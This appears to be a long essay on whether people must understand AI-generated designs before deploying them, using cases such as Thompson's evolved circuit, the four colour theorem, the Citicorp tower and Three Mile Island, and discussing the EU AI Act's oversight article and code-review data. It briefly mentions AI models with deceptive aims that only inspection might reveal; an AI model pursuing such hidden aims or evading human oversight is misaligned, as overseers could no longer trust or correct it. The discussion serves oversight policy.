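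No single person understands every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer employs people who understand the engines, the wings and the flight software. Zhu and colleagues say that a group understands something if its members have complementary knowledge, can find and combine the right expertise, can examine disagreements, and can keep all this up as people leave. Heidari and Mohseni warn that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything.

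Knowledge can also get lost between people who each understand their own part. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far an automatic system called MCAS could move the horizontal tail surface each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety analysis Boeing had given the regulator still used the lower figure, and some of the people assessing the danger did not know the new one, though others at Boeing did. Faulty sensor readings later triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died in the crashes. An organisation therefore needs someone who can answer questions that span teams, such as how a faulty sensor would make the tail move.

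### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson let a program that imitates evolution design an electronic circuit. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had 100 cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock and no external parts to measure time. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

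The program started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the tones, and measured how far apart the average output voltages were. The better configurations had more offspring, with a few random changes. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then held individual cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

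The circuit worked perfectly across the roughly 10 °C range in which it evolved, but at 43 °C its output began to flicker. When Thompson loaded the same configuration onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit relied on physical details of the silicon that the chip's makers never meant anyone to use.

Researchers who later analysed the circuit explained much of it, including how two of its three parts turn a brief burst of oscillation into a steady output, but not how it detects the length of an input pulse. The circuit is completely inactive while the input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending it responds according to how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The researchers guessed that a tiny stray charge slowly builds up or drains away during the pulse, but they could not confirm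 it.

People only partly understood the circuit. They could identify many of the parts that produced its behaviour, but they found its limits by testing it at other temperatures and in other places, rather than by predicting them. Thompson knew exactly how the evolutionary program worked, but that did not explain the circuit.

He had verified only that the circuit met its specification on one part of one chip, at roughly the temperature of his laboratory. It was harmless there, but no manufacturer could have put the configuration into thousands of products and expected all of them to work. Partial understanding did help with one practical worry, that the circuit might suddenly misbehave after months of normal operation. The researchers found that every cycle of the input resets the circuit to the same logical state, which makes this very unlikely.

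### Radio chips that engineers can't explain

Around the start of 2025, Karahan, Liu and colleagues, in a group led by Princeton University, published a method for designing wireless chips with AI in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*. They explain that engineers normally build such chips from hand-crafted circuits and pre-selected shapes. The AI instead starts from the required performance and produces irregular patterns of metal. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

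Engineers understand the physics. The equations for electric and magnetic fields are more than 150 years old, and a simulator can use them to calculate what any pattern will do. These calculations are slow, and Uday Khankhoje, a co-author quoted by MathWorks, says AI speeds them up. But engineers can't look at the pattern and say what a particular patch of metal is for, or how the signal would change without it.

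The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for a related problem with computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know every element that matters for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque to her if someone with her abilities could never know them all. A field simulation with billions of arithmetic steps is essentially opaque to every human.

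People can understand an object even when they can't follow the calculation that describes it. An engineer can't follow every step of a program that calculates stresses in a building, but she may still know which beam carries the load and why. De Regt and colleagues give the example of a stress map that highlights critical areas in colour, so that engineers can reason about the structure without doing the calculation themselves. Engineers could come to understand the radio chips in a similar way. An engineer who has to run the simulator to learn the effect of each new change doesn't understand the layout, but she is starting to understand it if she tries hundreds of changes and begins to predict the results.

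Conventional radio chips are an imperfect standard of comparison. Sengupta says designing them takes rare skills (Princeton University, 2025), so most electrical engineers wouldn't understand a conventional layout well either. But a specialist can usually say what its parts are for.

Engineers can verify a chip without understanding its design. They can make the chip, feed signals into it and measure what comes out. According to Electronics For You, the Princeton group did this with AI-generated layouts for wireless circuits, and the layouts matched or in some cases outperformed those of experienced engineers. The measurements apply to the signals and conditions the engineers tried.

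Whether such a chip is safe depends on where it is used, since a poor chip that would only drop a call in a phone could cause a crash if used in a car's radar. Use in cars is realistic. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes another automated method, from the University of Southern California, that reaches designs conventional engineering would not, for devices ranging from phones to autonomous vehicles.

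### The four colour theorem

Kempe had failed to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they used the computer to show that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. The smallest map needing a fifth colour could therefore be coloured with four, so no such map exists.

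In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, checking for themselves that every step holds. Nobody could do that here, because the computer had run for more than a thousand hours. Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant accepting a kind of experimental evidence in mathematics.

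His objection contains two complaints, and later work dealt with only one. Mathematicians could reasonably doubt that the original programs were free of errors, but in 2005 Georges Gonthier largely removed that doubt with a formal proof of the whole theorem. People still can't survey all the cases, and the formal proof doesn't give them a simple reason why each arrangement works.

Even so, mathematicians understand a good deal of the proof. According to Heidari and Mohseni, they came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. A mathematician can also predict, without trying to colour any maps, that the proof will fail on the surface of a doughnut. Appel and Haken's list depends on the fact that countries on a flat map have, on average, fewer than six neighbours. On a doughnut the average can be exactly six,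 so the argument breaks down, and some maps there do need seven colours.

Other mathematicians can safely build on the theorem because that requires only that it be true. To adapt its proof to a new problem, they would need to understand the proof. Heidari and Mohseni worry that AI-generated proofs may not even have an overall strategy that people understand.

### Drugs with no known mechanism

Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they cause unconsciousness. They still don't fully know how lithium steadies mood, though they have prescribed it for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century. Heidari and Mohseni cite both as treatments that medicine could use before anyone completely understood them.

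Trials have shown that lithium works better than a placebo. This evidence is weaker than a proof about a circuit because it establishes only an average effect among the participants, and a particular patient may not benefit.

Doctors also know a lot about lithium, even though its mechanism is unknown. The kidneys remove it from the body, and an effective dose is not far below a poisonous one. A doctor can therefore predict that dehydration, kidney disease or some common painkillers will push the level in a patient's blood too high. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, she understands lithium adequately for the purpose of prescribing it safely. A chemist designing a better drug for the same illness would need to know what lithium does in the brain.

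### Whether understanding and verification imply each other

For each case, the table shows what the best-informed people understood about the design, what someone had verified, and whether the design was safe to use.

| Case | Understood? | Verified? | Safe to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging valve controller | Yes | No, it misses its deadline after a sudden jump | No |
| Thompson's circuit | In part, but not how it measures time | Only on one part of one chip, near laboratory temperature | Yes, in a laboratory |
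| AI-designed radio chips | The physics, but not the layout | Yes, by measurements on finished chips | Depends on the device |
| Four colour theorem | The strategy, but not every case | Yes, by formal proof | Yes, as a basis for other mathematics |
| Lithium | How the body removes it, but not how it steadies mood | Yes, in clinical trials, as an average effect | Yes, with regular blood tests |

People can verify something without understanding how it works, as the radio chips and lithium show. By contrast, the engineer knows from understanding the averaging controller that it breaks its specification.

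Understanding a good design doesn't guarantee that every detail is correct, either. An engineer who can predict how the simpler valve controller responds to a broken wire or a slow loop may still overlook the typing error in its comparison.

Each of the two properties still helps with the other. Someone who trusts a proof that the valve opens within 100 ms can predict that it will, even if she has never seen the program. If a colleague then slows the loop, she can no longer rely on that prediction, because the proof was about the old version. An engineer who knows where the 70 ms delay comes from can tell at once that the change is dangerous. Understanding can also greatly reduce the work of verification, as it does for the 64-bit adder.

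A design can be proved correct and completely understood and still be unsafe. Neither a proof of the valve controller nor a complete understanding of it would protect the vessel from a runaway reaction that nobody had considered. Safety also depends on what happens when something goes wrong. Lithium is safe enough to prescribe largely because doctors keep measuring its level in the patient's blood, and anaesthetics are safe because someone watches the patient throughout the operation. A relief valve usually gets much less attention because it may stay shut for years before the plant needs it.

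## The case for requiring human understanding before deployment

A relief valve that stays shut for years gives its owners few chances to learn from small failures. The first real test of its controller may be a serious accident, so anyone who wants to find the faults has to find them before the plant starts up. Some engineers and researchers conclude that people should have to understand such a design before they put it into use. Their argument has five premises:

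1. Checks cover only what someone thought to specify.
2. A person who understands a design can notice hazards that nobody specified.
3. Some failures are permanent.
4. People must be able to repair the design and respond when it fails.
5. Someone must answer for the design.

The conclusion is that people should understand a design before they deploy it, at least when its failure could do permanent harm. This follows from the premises only if we also assume that no method requiring fewer resources would work as well, and many critics dispute that assumption rather than the premises.

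### Hazards that nobody specified

Neither a proof nor an automated test is likely to reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down. Physical trials are a partial exception. If a prototype vessel shook violently when the valve opened, the engineers on site would notice even if no requirement mentioned vibration. But they would have to test the conditions that cause the shaking and recognise it as a problem.

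Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that an AI designer may miss requirements that seem obvious to people and are hard to express. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in chip design in *Academia x Industry*, a joint paper from Meta, New York University and Stanford University. Every chip organisation depends on things its engineers know but have never recorded, such as why a certain signal is allowed to break the usual timing rules. An AI system that lacks this knowledge can violate an assumption without anyone noticing.

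Lee and colleagues want companies to write this knowledge down in a form that machines can use. Each lesson would then become a requirement that software can check, which would shrink the gap for familiar kinds of design. This would help less with new kinds, whose hazards nobody has encountered yet.

The Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York, shows how understanding a design can reveal a danger that checking it against the building code would miss. It stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. The city's code required engineers to calculate only the effect of wind blowing straight at a face. In 1978, after the tower had opened, a student's questions led its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to work out what wind striking a corner would do. He found that it would increase the load on some braces by 40%. The builders had also bolted joints that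 he had meant them to weld. He concluded that a storm could bring the tower down, and welders secretly reinforced the joints at night.

The case also shows how unreliable this safeguard is. LeMessurier understood the tower better than anyone, yet for years he didn't ask about corner winds. When he did consider them, his understanding was enough to identify a possible hazard but not to judge how serious it was. The US standards agency NIST later recalculated the wind loads with modern methods and found that corner winds were not the threat he had feared.

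A critic can also point out that an AI reviewer might have asked the student's question. This is consistent with the premise, which is only that a person who understands a design can notice such hazards. If AI reviewers turn out to be better at noticing them, this part of the case for human understanding will weaken.

### Failures that nobody can reverse

Lee and colleagues point out that fixing a bug in a finished chip is exceptionally expensive, and nobody can reverse an explosion. These are good reasons for caution, but some precautions take less effort than understanding a design. For example, a company could try a new design in a few places first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong.

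Suppose the valve controller has a hidden fault that makes one vessel in a hundred burst each year. A company that installs it on 500 vessels can expect five to burst in the first year. If the company starts with ten vessels, there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none will burst that year and the fault will stay hidden. A small trial limits the damage from a rare fault but is unlikely to reveal it, so the company still needs another way to find the fault before installing the controller on more vessels.

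Waiting can also do permanent harm. Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that insisting on human-led research could let people die if AI could cure a disease years sooner. They reply that doctors can use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers work out why it works, and they concede that in an extreme emergency speed may matter more than understanding. Engineers face the same choice when the existing controller is more likely to fail than the new one, because every month they spend studying the new design adds to the risk.

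### Repairs and emergencies

In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the controls had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

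Whoever wired the light presumably knew what it showed, but that didn't help the operators. If the purpose of understanding is to respond to failures, the people who run the plant need it at least as much as the engineer who approves the design. They also need enough time to use it. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours, but a runaway reaction that adds 10 bar per second would raise the pressure from 9 bar to the pressure vessel's 12 bar rating in 0.3 seconds. No operator can respond that quickly, so understanding helps with such failures only if someone uses it before the failure begins.

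Repairs usually allow more time. If a plant can shut down safely while engineers study a faulty controller, nobody needs to understand the controller before deployment. An AI system might also repair the design faster than people could. Zhu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an AI system deploys a verified repair immediately, while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate environment to learn from it.

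Heidari and Mohseni worry about what happens if people lose access to the AI system. They want a community to keep the skills to carry on without depending on any one system, and these skills are hard to build quickly. They cite an experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well afterwards and were worse at debugging, without saving a significant amount of time. The need for repairs is therefore a strong reason to keep some engineers who understand this type of design, but a weaker reason to hold back each new design until someone has understood it.

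### Answering for a design

If the vessel bursts, the victims and the authorities will want to know who approved the controller and why. Göpfert and colleagues list four ways computers already weaken accountability: so many people contribute that no one seems responsible, people regard bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it. Göpfert and colleagues expect AI agents to make this worse, because it will be harder to trace an error to something a user did.

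A company can accept liability for a product that none of its staff understand, and buy insurance. That may be enough to compensate victims, but someone also has to explain what went wrong and decide whether the other 499 vessels are safe to run. An engineer who understands a design can also refuse to approve it, or tell the public about a danger that the company wants to hide. Göpfert and colleagues fear that companies will become less sensitive to unethical behaviour if they replace such engineers with software.

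Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Zhu and colleagues argue that accountability requires understanding suited to the person's role, access to the evidence, the authority to decide and a chance to respond. They add that ignorance is not always an excuse, because an organisation may have had a duty to acquire the knowledge.

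### Relying on what other people understand

People use aircraft, medicines and banks that no single person fully understands, but Heidari and Mohseni give a reason to demand more of an AI-generated valve controller. They argue that when one person stops understanding something, the knowledge has usually passed to someone else, such as a toolmaker or a specialist, whom others can question. AI can take over a task without anyone retaining the understanding it required.

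People have sometimes deployed technology that nobody fully understood, even when they designed it themselves. In the 2000s the US government needed to make more Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads, after a break of more than ten years. It had kept few records, and most of the experienced staff had left. When engineers reproduced the old process, the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original version had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the people who first made it had not known.

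Fogbank shows that institutions managed to use designs people did not fully understand long before AI, and that a gap in understanding can stay hidden until someone has to rebuild what was designed. It supports requiring that somebody understand the design, but it does not settle how many people need to understand it or how soon.

### Believing that one understands

In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to write down how each one worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could likewise lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do.

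Any rule that relies on engineers to say whether they understand a design has a serious problem, because they may be wrong. Göpfert and colleagues cite studies in which software developers who used AI tools were overconfident about the security of their code. Lee and colleagues report that designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works. A signature from someone who is overconfident or cannot explain the design could be worse than none, because it might persuade other people to stop checking.

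The experiments also suggest a remedy, since participants judged their own understanding more realistically once they had to explain something. Approval could depend on a test involving an unfamiliar change to the controller, instead of on the engineer's word that she understands it. How she studies the design also matters. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor improved learning. If a company lets the AI designer write the engineer's answers, the test will delay deployment without improving her understanding.

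### Permission based on measured checking

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper from 2026, argues against requiring people to explain an AI model's inner workings before they deploy it. Patients let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches each decision. They rely on training, examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper recommends treating AI the same way, with permission for one specific use at a time.

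Under this scheme, a deployment must have six properties: a defined area of use, outputs that others can check independently, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing permission. Each property scores 1 if present and 0 if missing, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A valve controller with five of the properties and no monitoring plan would average 0.83, but its overall score would be 0, so it would not get permission.

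The paper gives two kinds of evidence that explanation is the wrong test. In a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it, and knowing what was inside the model did not correct its answers. The paper also cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US. Only 62 had a forward-looking study to monitor the device after its release, and better explanations would not have made up for the missing monitoring.

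These are good arguments against requiring an AI model to be explained before it is used, but they don't transfer easily to the designs it produces. Nobody inspects a surgeon's neurons, but the surgeon understands anatomy, examiners test her on it, and her colleagues can ask why she made a particular cut. For the valve controller, the AI model corresponds to the surgeon's brain and the program corresponds to the operation. An engineer can leave the model unexplained and still require that someone understand the program.

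Monitoring is also least informative for the designs that worry people most. A hospital can find out within months whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours, but a plant may run for ten years without needing its relief valve. The paper accepts that looking inside a model is necessary where that is the only reliable way to detect a deceptive aim. By the same reasoning, understanding a design is necessary where that is the only reliable way to find a particular kind of hazard.

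### Designs that nobody can understand

Requiring human understanding could rule out useful designs, such as the radio chips with layouts people can't explain. It could even rule out the most valuable designs if Yudkowsky is right that no output of a very capable AI system is both powerful enough for his purpose and safe for people to approve. A company that accepted the requirement might lose to a competitor that didn't.

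The loss in performance from requiring human understanding varies a great deal. Research cited in *The Open-Box Fallacy* found that COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was no more accurate on one set of records than a simple model with two inputs. For the radio chips, however, giving up the opaque designs would mean worse performance in some cases.

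Engineers can often avoid the choice by keeping the opaque part out of safety-critical decisions. An AI-designed optimiser that nobody understands could set the temperatures in a chemical plant while a separate relief system, simple enough for one person to understand completely, protects the vessel. Process plants already separate safety systems from everyday controls for similar reasons. This works when a simple device can detect the danger and there is a safe action to take. A car's radar is a poor fit because when it misses a lorry, its output shows an empty road, and a simple backup cannot detect the error without a sensor of its own.

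### Responsible charge

US law already makes engineers personally responsible for some designs. For many buildings and public works, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the drawings. The seal means that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, which state laws commonly define as direct control and personal supervision.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that an engineer in responsible charge must take an active part in the design from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished drawings is not enough. An engineer who receives a complete design from an AI system, studies it carefully and finds no fault would therefore not meet this standard. The society's code of ethics also forbids engineers to sign plans in a field where they lack competence.

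In 2024 the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these rules to AI. An environmental engineer used AI-assisted drafting software to produce plans for changes to a client's groundwater system and gave the plans only a superficial review. The client found dimensions that didn't line up and missing safety features that local rules required. The board decided that using the software was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge. It had taken a similar view in 1998 of an engineer who began selling design services outside his experience after buying a CD-ROM that promised to make the work easy.

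Responsible charge requires participation, competence and supervision. An engineer who meets all three will usually understand the design, but nobody tests whether she can predict its behaviour under changed conditions. Many states also exempt from this requirement engineers who work on their own employer's products, so much of the work on chips, cars and factory controllers needs no seal.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

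The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. It regulates AI systems while people are using them, with the strictest duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
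- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

These duties are mostly about oversight. Someone could learn when an AI system tends to fail, and how to switch it off, without knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Article 14 also doesn't seem to cover the valve controller. A program that compares a reading with 9 bar is ordinary software, even if an AI system wrote it, and that AI system is not part of the vessel. If an AI system operated the valve, it would probably count as a safety component, and the article could then apply.

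No company has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Machinery will get equivalent requirements under separate legislation by the later date. The regulation also softened a duty to train staff, so companies must support their employees' knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

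Enforcement will be difficult without an agreed measure of good oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the problem of setting clear standards for effective oversight. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the duty to make people aware of over-reliance is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the problem. For example, an overseer who understands automation bias may still approve everything if she has thirty seconds for each decision.

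### How much understanding to require

A law or company policy could require people to understand every part of a design, its architecture, or only its specification. It could also require only that they can get an explanation on request. The table shows how each requirement applies to faults in different versions of the valve controller.

| Requirement | What people must be able to do | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
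|---|---|---|---|
| Every part | Explain each line of code and each component | The typing error, the averaging delay and the effect of a broken sensor wire | A runaway reaction, if nobody looks beyond the controller |
| Architecture | Explain what the main parts do, what passes between them and what follows if one fails | The averaging delay and the broken wire | The typing error |
| Specification only | Explain why each requirement exists and what it leaves out | The reaction that adds 10 bar per second | Faults inside the program |
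| Explanation on demand | Get an answer to any question about the design and check it | Whatever someone thinks to ask about | Everything else |

A person can realistically understand every part of a program of a few hundred lines, but no one can do this for a modern processor. A rule requiring such understanding for every design would either stop most large projects or encourage people to approve designs they hadn't understood.

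Understanding only the specification makes more sense when a complete formal proof shows that the program meets it, because the proof rules out violations the engineer can't see. Without a proof, she would know what the controller should do but have little idea whether it does it.

For most large designs, the architecture is the best place to start requiring human understanding. Lee and colleagues come close to this view. They say chip designers who work with AI must know enough to see why the constraints exist, recognise when a result is physically impossible and turn their judgement into tests. They also think designers need to have struggled at least once with the hard parts of the job, such as getting every signal to arrive on time. A sensible rule for the chemical plant would require engineers to understand the architecture and specification of the whole plant, and every part of the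 relief system.

Explanation on demand has the longest history in writing about advanced AI. Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) outlines an engineering system made of narrow AI specialists. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses the requirements with the user in words and diagrams. A second component turns the requirements into a formal physical description of the task, and other specialists generate designs, test them in simulation and score them. An explainer then translates physical descriptions back into a form the user can follow. It can also report requirements that are ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to meet.

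Drexler wanted to get superhuman engineering from AI systems without giving them the broad knowledge and long-range goals that would make them dangerous agents, so he separated the components that talk to people from the ones that do the engineering. The component that explains a design works from a description of it, so the user doesn't have to rely on the designer's own account. This advantage matters more now that AI systems design real products. The explainer could still leave out something important, such as the risk of a runaway reaction, and a user who doesn't ask about it may never hear of it. Drexler wanted the system to explain designs to its users, but he did not make their understanding a condition for building anything.

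### Choosing what to understand first

If AI systems produce designs faster than people can understand them, engineers will have to choose which ones to study. In October 2026 Heidari and Mohseni proposed that researchers first try to understand the scientific findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect people's decisions about goals and values. Researchers would also state in their papers whether any human can explain a result, and point out when an argument relies on a result that nobody can explain.

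The same order suits engineering. A relief-valve controller would come before a program that schedules deliveries. A timing routine shared by 400 different controllers might come before any one of those controllers, because a single mistake in it could disable them all.

But people can use this order only if they already know which failures would be serious, and that takes some understanding of the whole system. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS used an outdated figure for how far the system could move the tail, so anyone who set priorities from that document could have underestimated the danger. This is another reason to require that people understand the architecture first. The proposal is also weaker than a ban on deploying designs that nobody understands. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use a verified result immediately, as long as they label it and someone works on explaining it.

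In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues went further and argued that understanding would be valuable even if it never caught an error. In proposing "understanding-first" engineering, they assume that AI produces and checks results more reliably without human help. They still want people to understand the results because understanding helps people decide what to aim for, act effectively, govern themselves collectively and satisfy their curiosity. For example, an engineer who studies a proven valve controller might realise that the plant could run at a lower pressure and need less protection, a possibility nobody had asked the AI system to consider.

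They illustrate the approach with two invented cases, an energy technology that AI discovers and a set of public investment decisions, so no one has yet measured whether it works. They also state that understanding need not come before every action. In most cases, people would learn alongside the deployed system or after it, on a separate schedule and budget.

Curiosity is therefore no reason to delay a relief valve that would make a plant safer today. Self-government can justify a delay, because some decisions belong to people who have to understand them first. Residents voting on whether to allow a chemical plant near their homes need to know beforehand what could go wrong and who would be hurt, even if every proof about the plant is correct.

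## How much people can check, and how well

A rule that people must understand a design, or at least approve it, works only if they have time to study the design and can find its flaws. Researchers have measured both, mostly for software, where companies record every change.

### How fast people can read

In 1976 Michael Fagan published an inspection method he had developed at IBM, in which about four people studied a program separately and then met to go through it at about 150 lines an hour. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, who had analysed records of programmers reviewing code on their own, recommended going no faster than 200 lines an hour. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, set a looser limit of 300 to 500 lines an hour in a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. In 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer faults per line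 than average, although some may have gone faster because the code was simple.

The C compiler that AI agents wrote is about 100,000 lines long. At 300 lines an hour, reading that much code takes about 333 hours, or just over eight working weeks. That assumes eight hours of careful reading a day, but reviewers at Cisco found few new faults after the first 60 to 90 minutes. A reviewer who can manage three good hours a day would need 111 working days, or about 22 weeks. At Fagan's pace, the meetings would take 667 hours, or about 2,700 hours of work for four people, not counting preparation.

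The valve controller is a few hundred lines long, so one person can read it in an hour or two. Lack of time is a poor excuse for not reading a program that short, though it is a real obstacle with large programs.

One large experiment found little evidence that AI-written code takes longer to read than code people write. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Borg and colleagues tested 151 professional developers in two stages. In the first stage, AI assistance cut median task time by 30.7%. In the second, different developers extended the resulting programs without AI. They took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest, and their work was about as good. People helped write all of this code, so the result may not apply to programs that agents write alone.

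### Review queues at software companies

Programmers usually submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time output per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. If developers review each other's work, each must do about twice as many reviews to give every change the same attention as before.

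Waiting times can grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time from submission to the end of review is

1 / (m − a),

where m is the number of changes the team can review per day and a is the number that arrive. A team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 4.5 needs 0.18 days on average. If arrivals double to 9, the average rises to a full day, about 5.5 times as long, even though nobody reads any more slowly. If more than 10 arrive each day, the queue never stops growing.

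Data from several companies show increases of this size. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that in a 2025 dataset of more than 10,000 developers, those with AI coding assistants merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over two years. Median time in review rose by 441% in that dataset, according to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Some teams seem to have coped by skipping review, since Hyrax's *The Review Gap Is Now Measurable* (2026) cites a 31.3% rise in changes merged without it.

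Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers believe they have a problem to measure. Its data also can't show how much of the increase AI caused, because companies changed in other ways over those two years.

LinearB, which also sells tools for managing software teams, found a similar delay in a different set of companies. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) draws on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. Pull requests from AI agents waited 17.6 hours for a review to start, compared with 3.4 hours for work done without AI, according to LinearB's *AI in software development*. Once reviewers started, they finished reviewing the agents' work faster, perhaps because they found it simpler or read it less carefully.

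Teams merged 32.7% of the AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of the unassisted ones. Some of the unmerged AI pull requests were probably faulty, but others may have been experiments that took so little effort to produce that nobody minded dropping them.

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, conclude that AI mainly amplifies what an organisation is already good or bad at. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, add that developers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. DORA's 2026 report, as summarised in Kodus' *DORA 2026*, predicts that productivity will dip when a company first adopts AI, partly because of the extra reviewing. Google sells AI coding tools and so has a reason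 to understate the work of reviewing, while Kodus sells automated code review and has a reason to overstate it, but both describe reviewing as a large part of the work AI adds.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. This figure measures how often the AI needed help, not how well anyone checked the result, because a person can steer a change with one sentence and then approve it unread.

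The 88% figure helps explain why faster code generation has not sped up everything else. If human work takes up half the time for a change, even instant code generation can only double output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

### Chips that fail the first time

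Before AI agents arrived, chip companies already spent more effort on checking than on designing. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which the average project had, at its peak, more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers. The designers spent about half their time on verification, so verification took the equivalent of about 20 of the 26 engineers, or 77% of the engineering effort.

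Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports on the latest round of a survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design and verification software. Of the 604 participants, 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on reconfigurable ones. Verification took up roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of participants working on custom chips reported "first-silicon success", meaning that the first version back from the factory was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. The two rounds recruited participants in the same way, so they are reasonably comparable, but earlier rounds used a different method.

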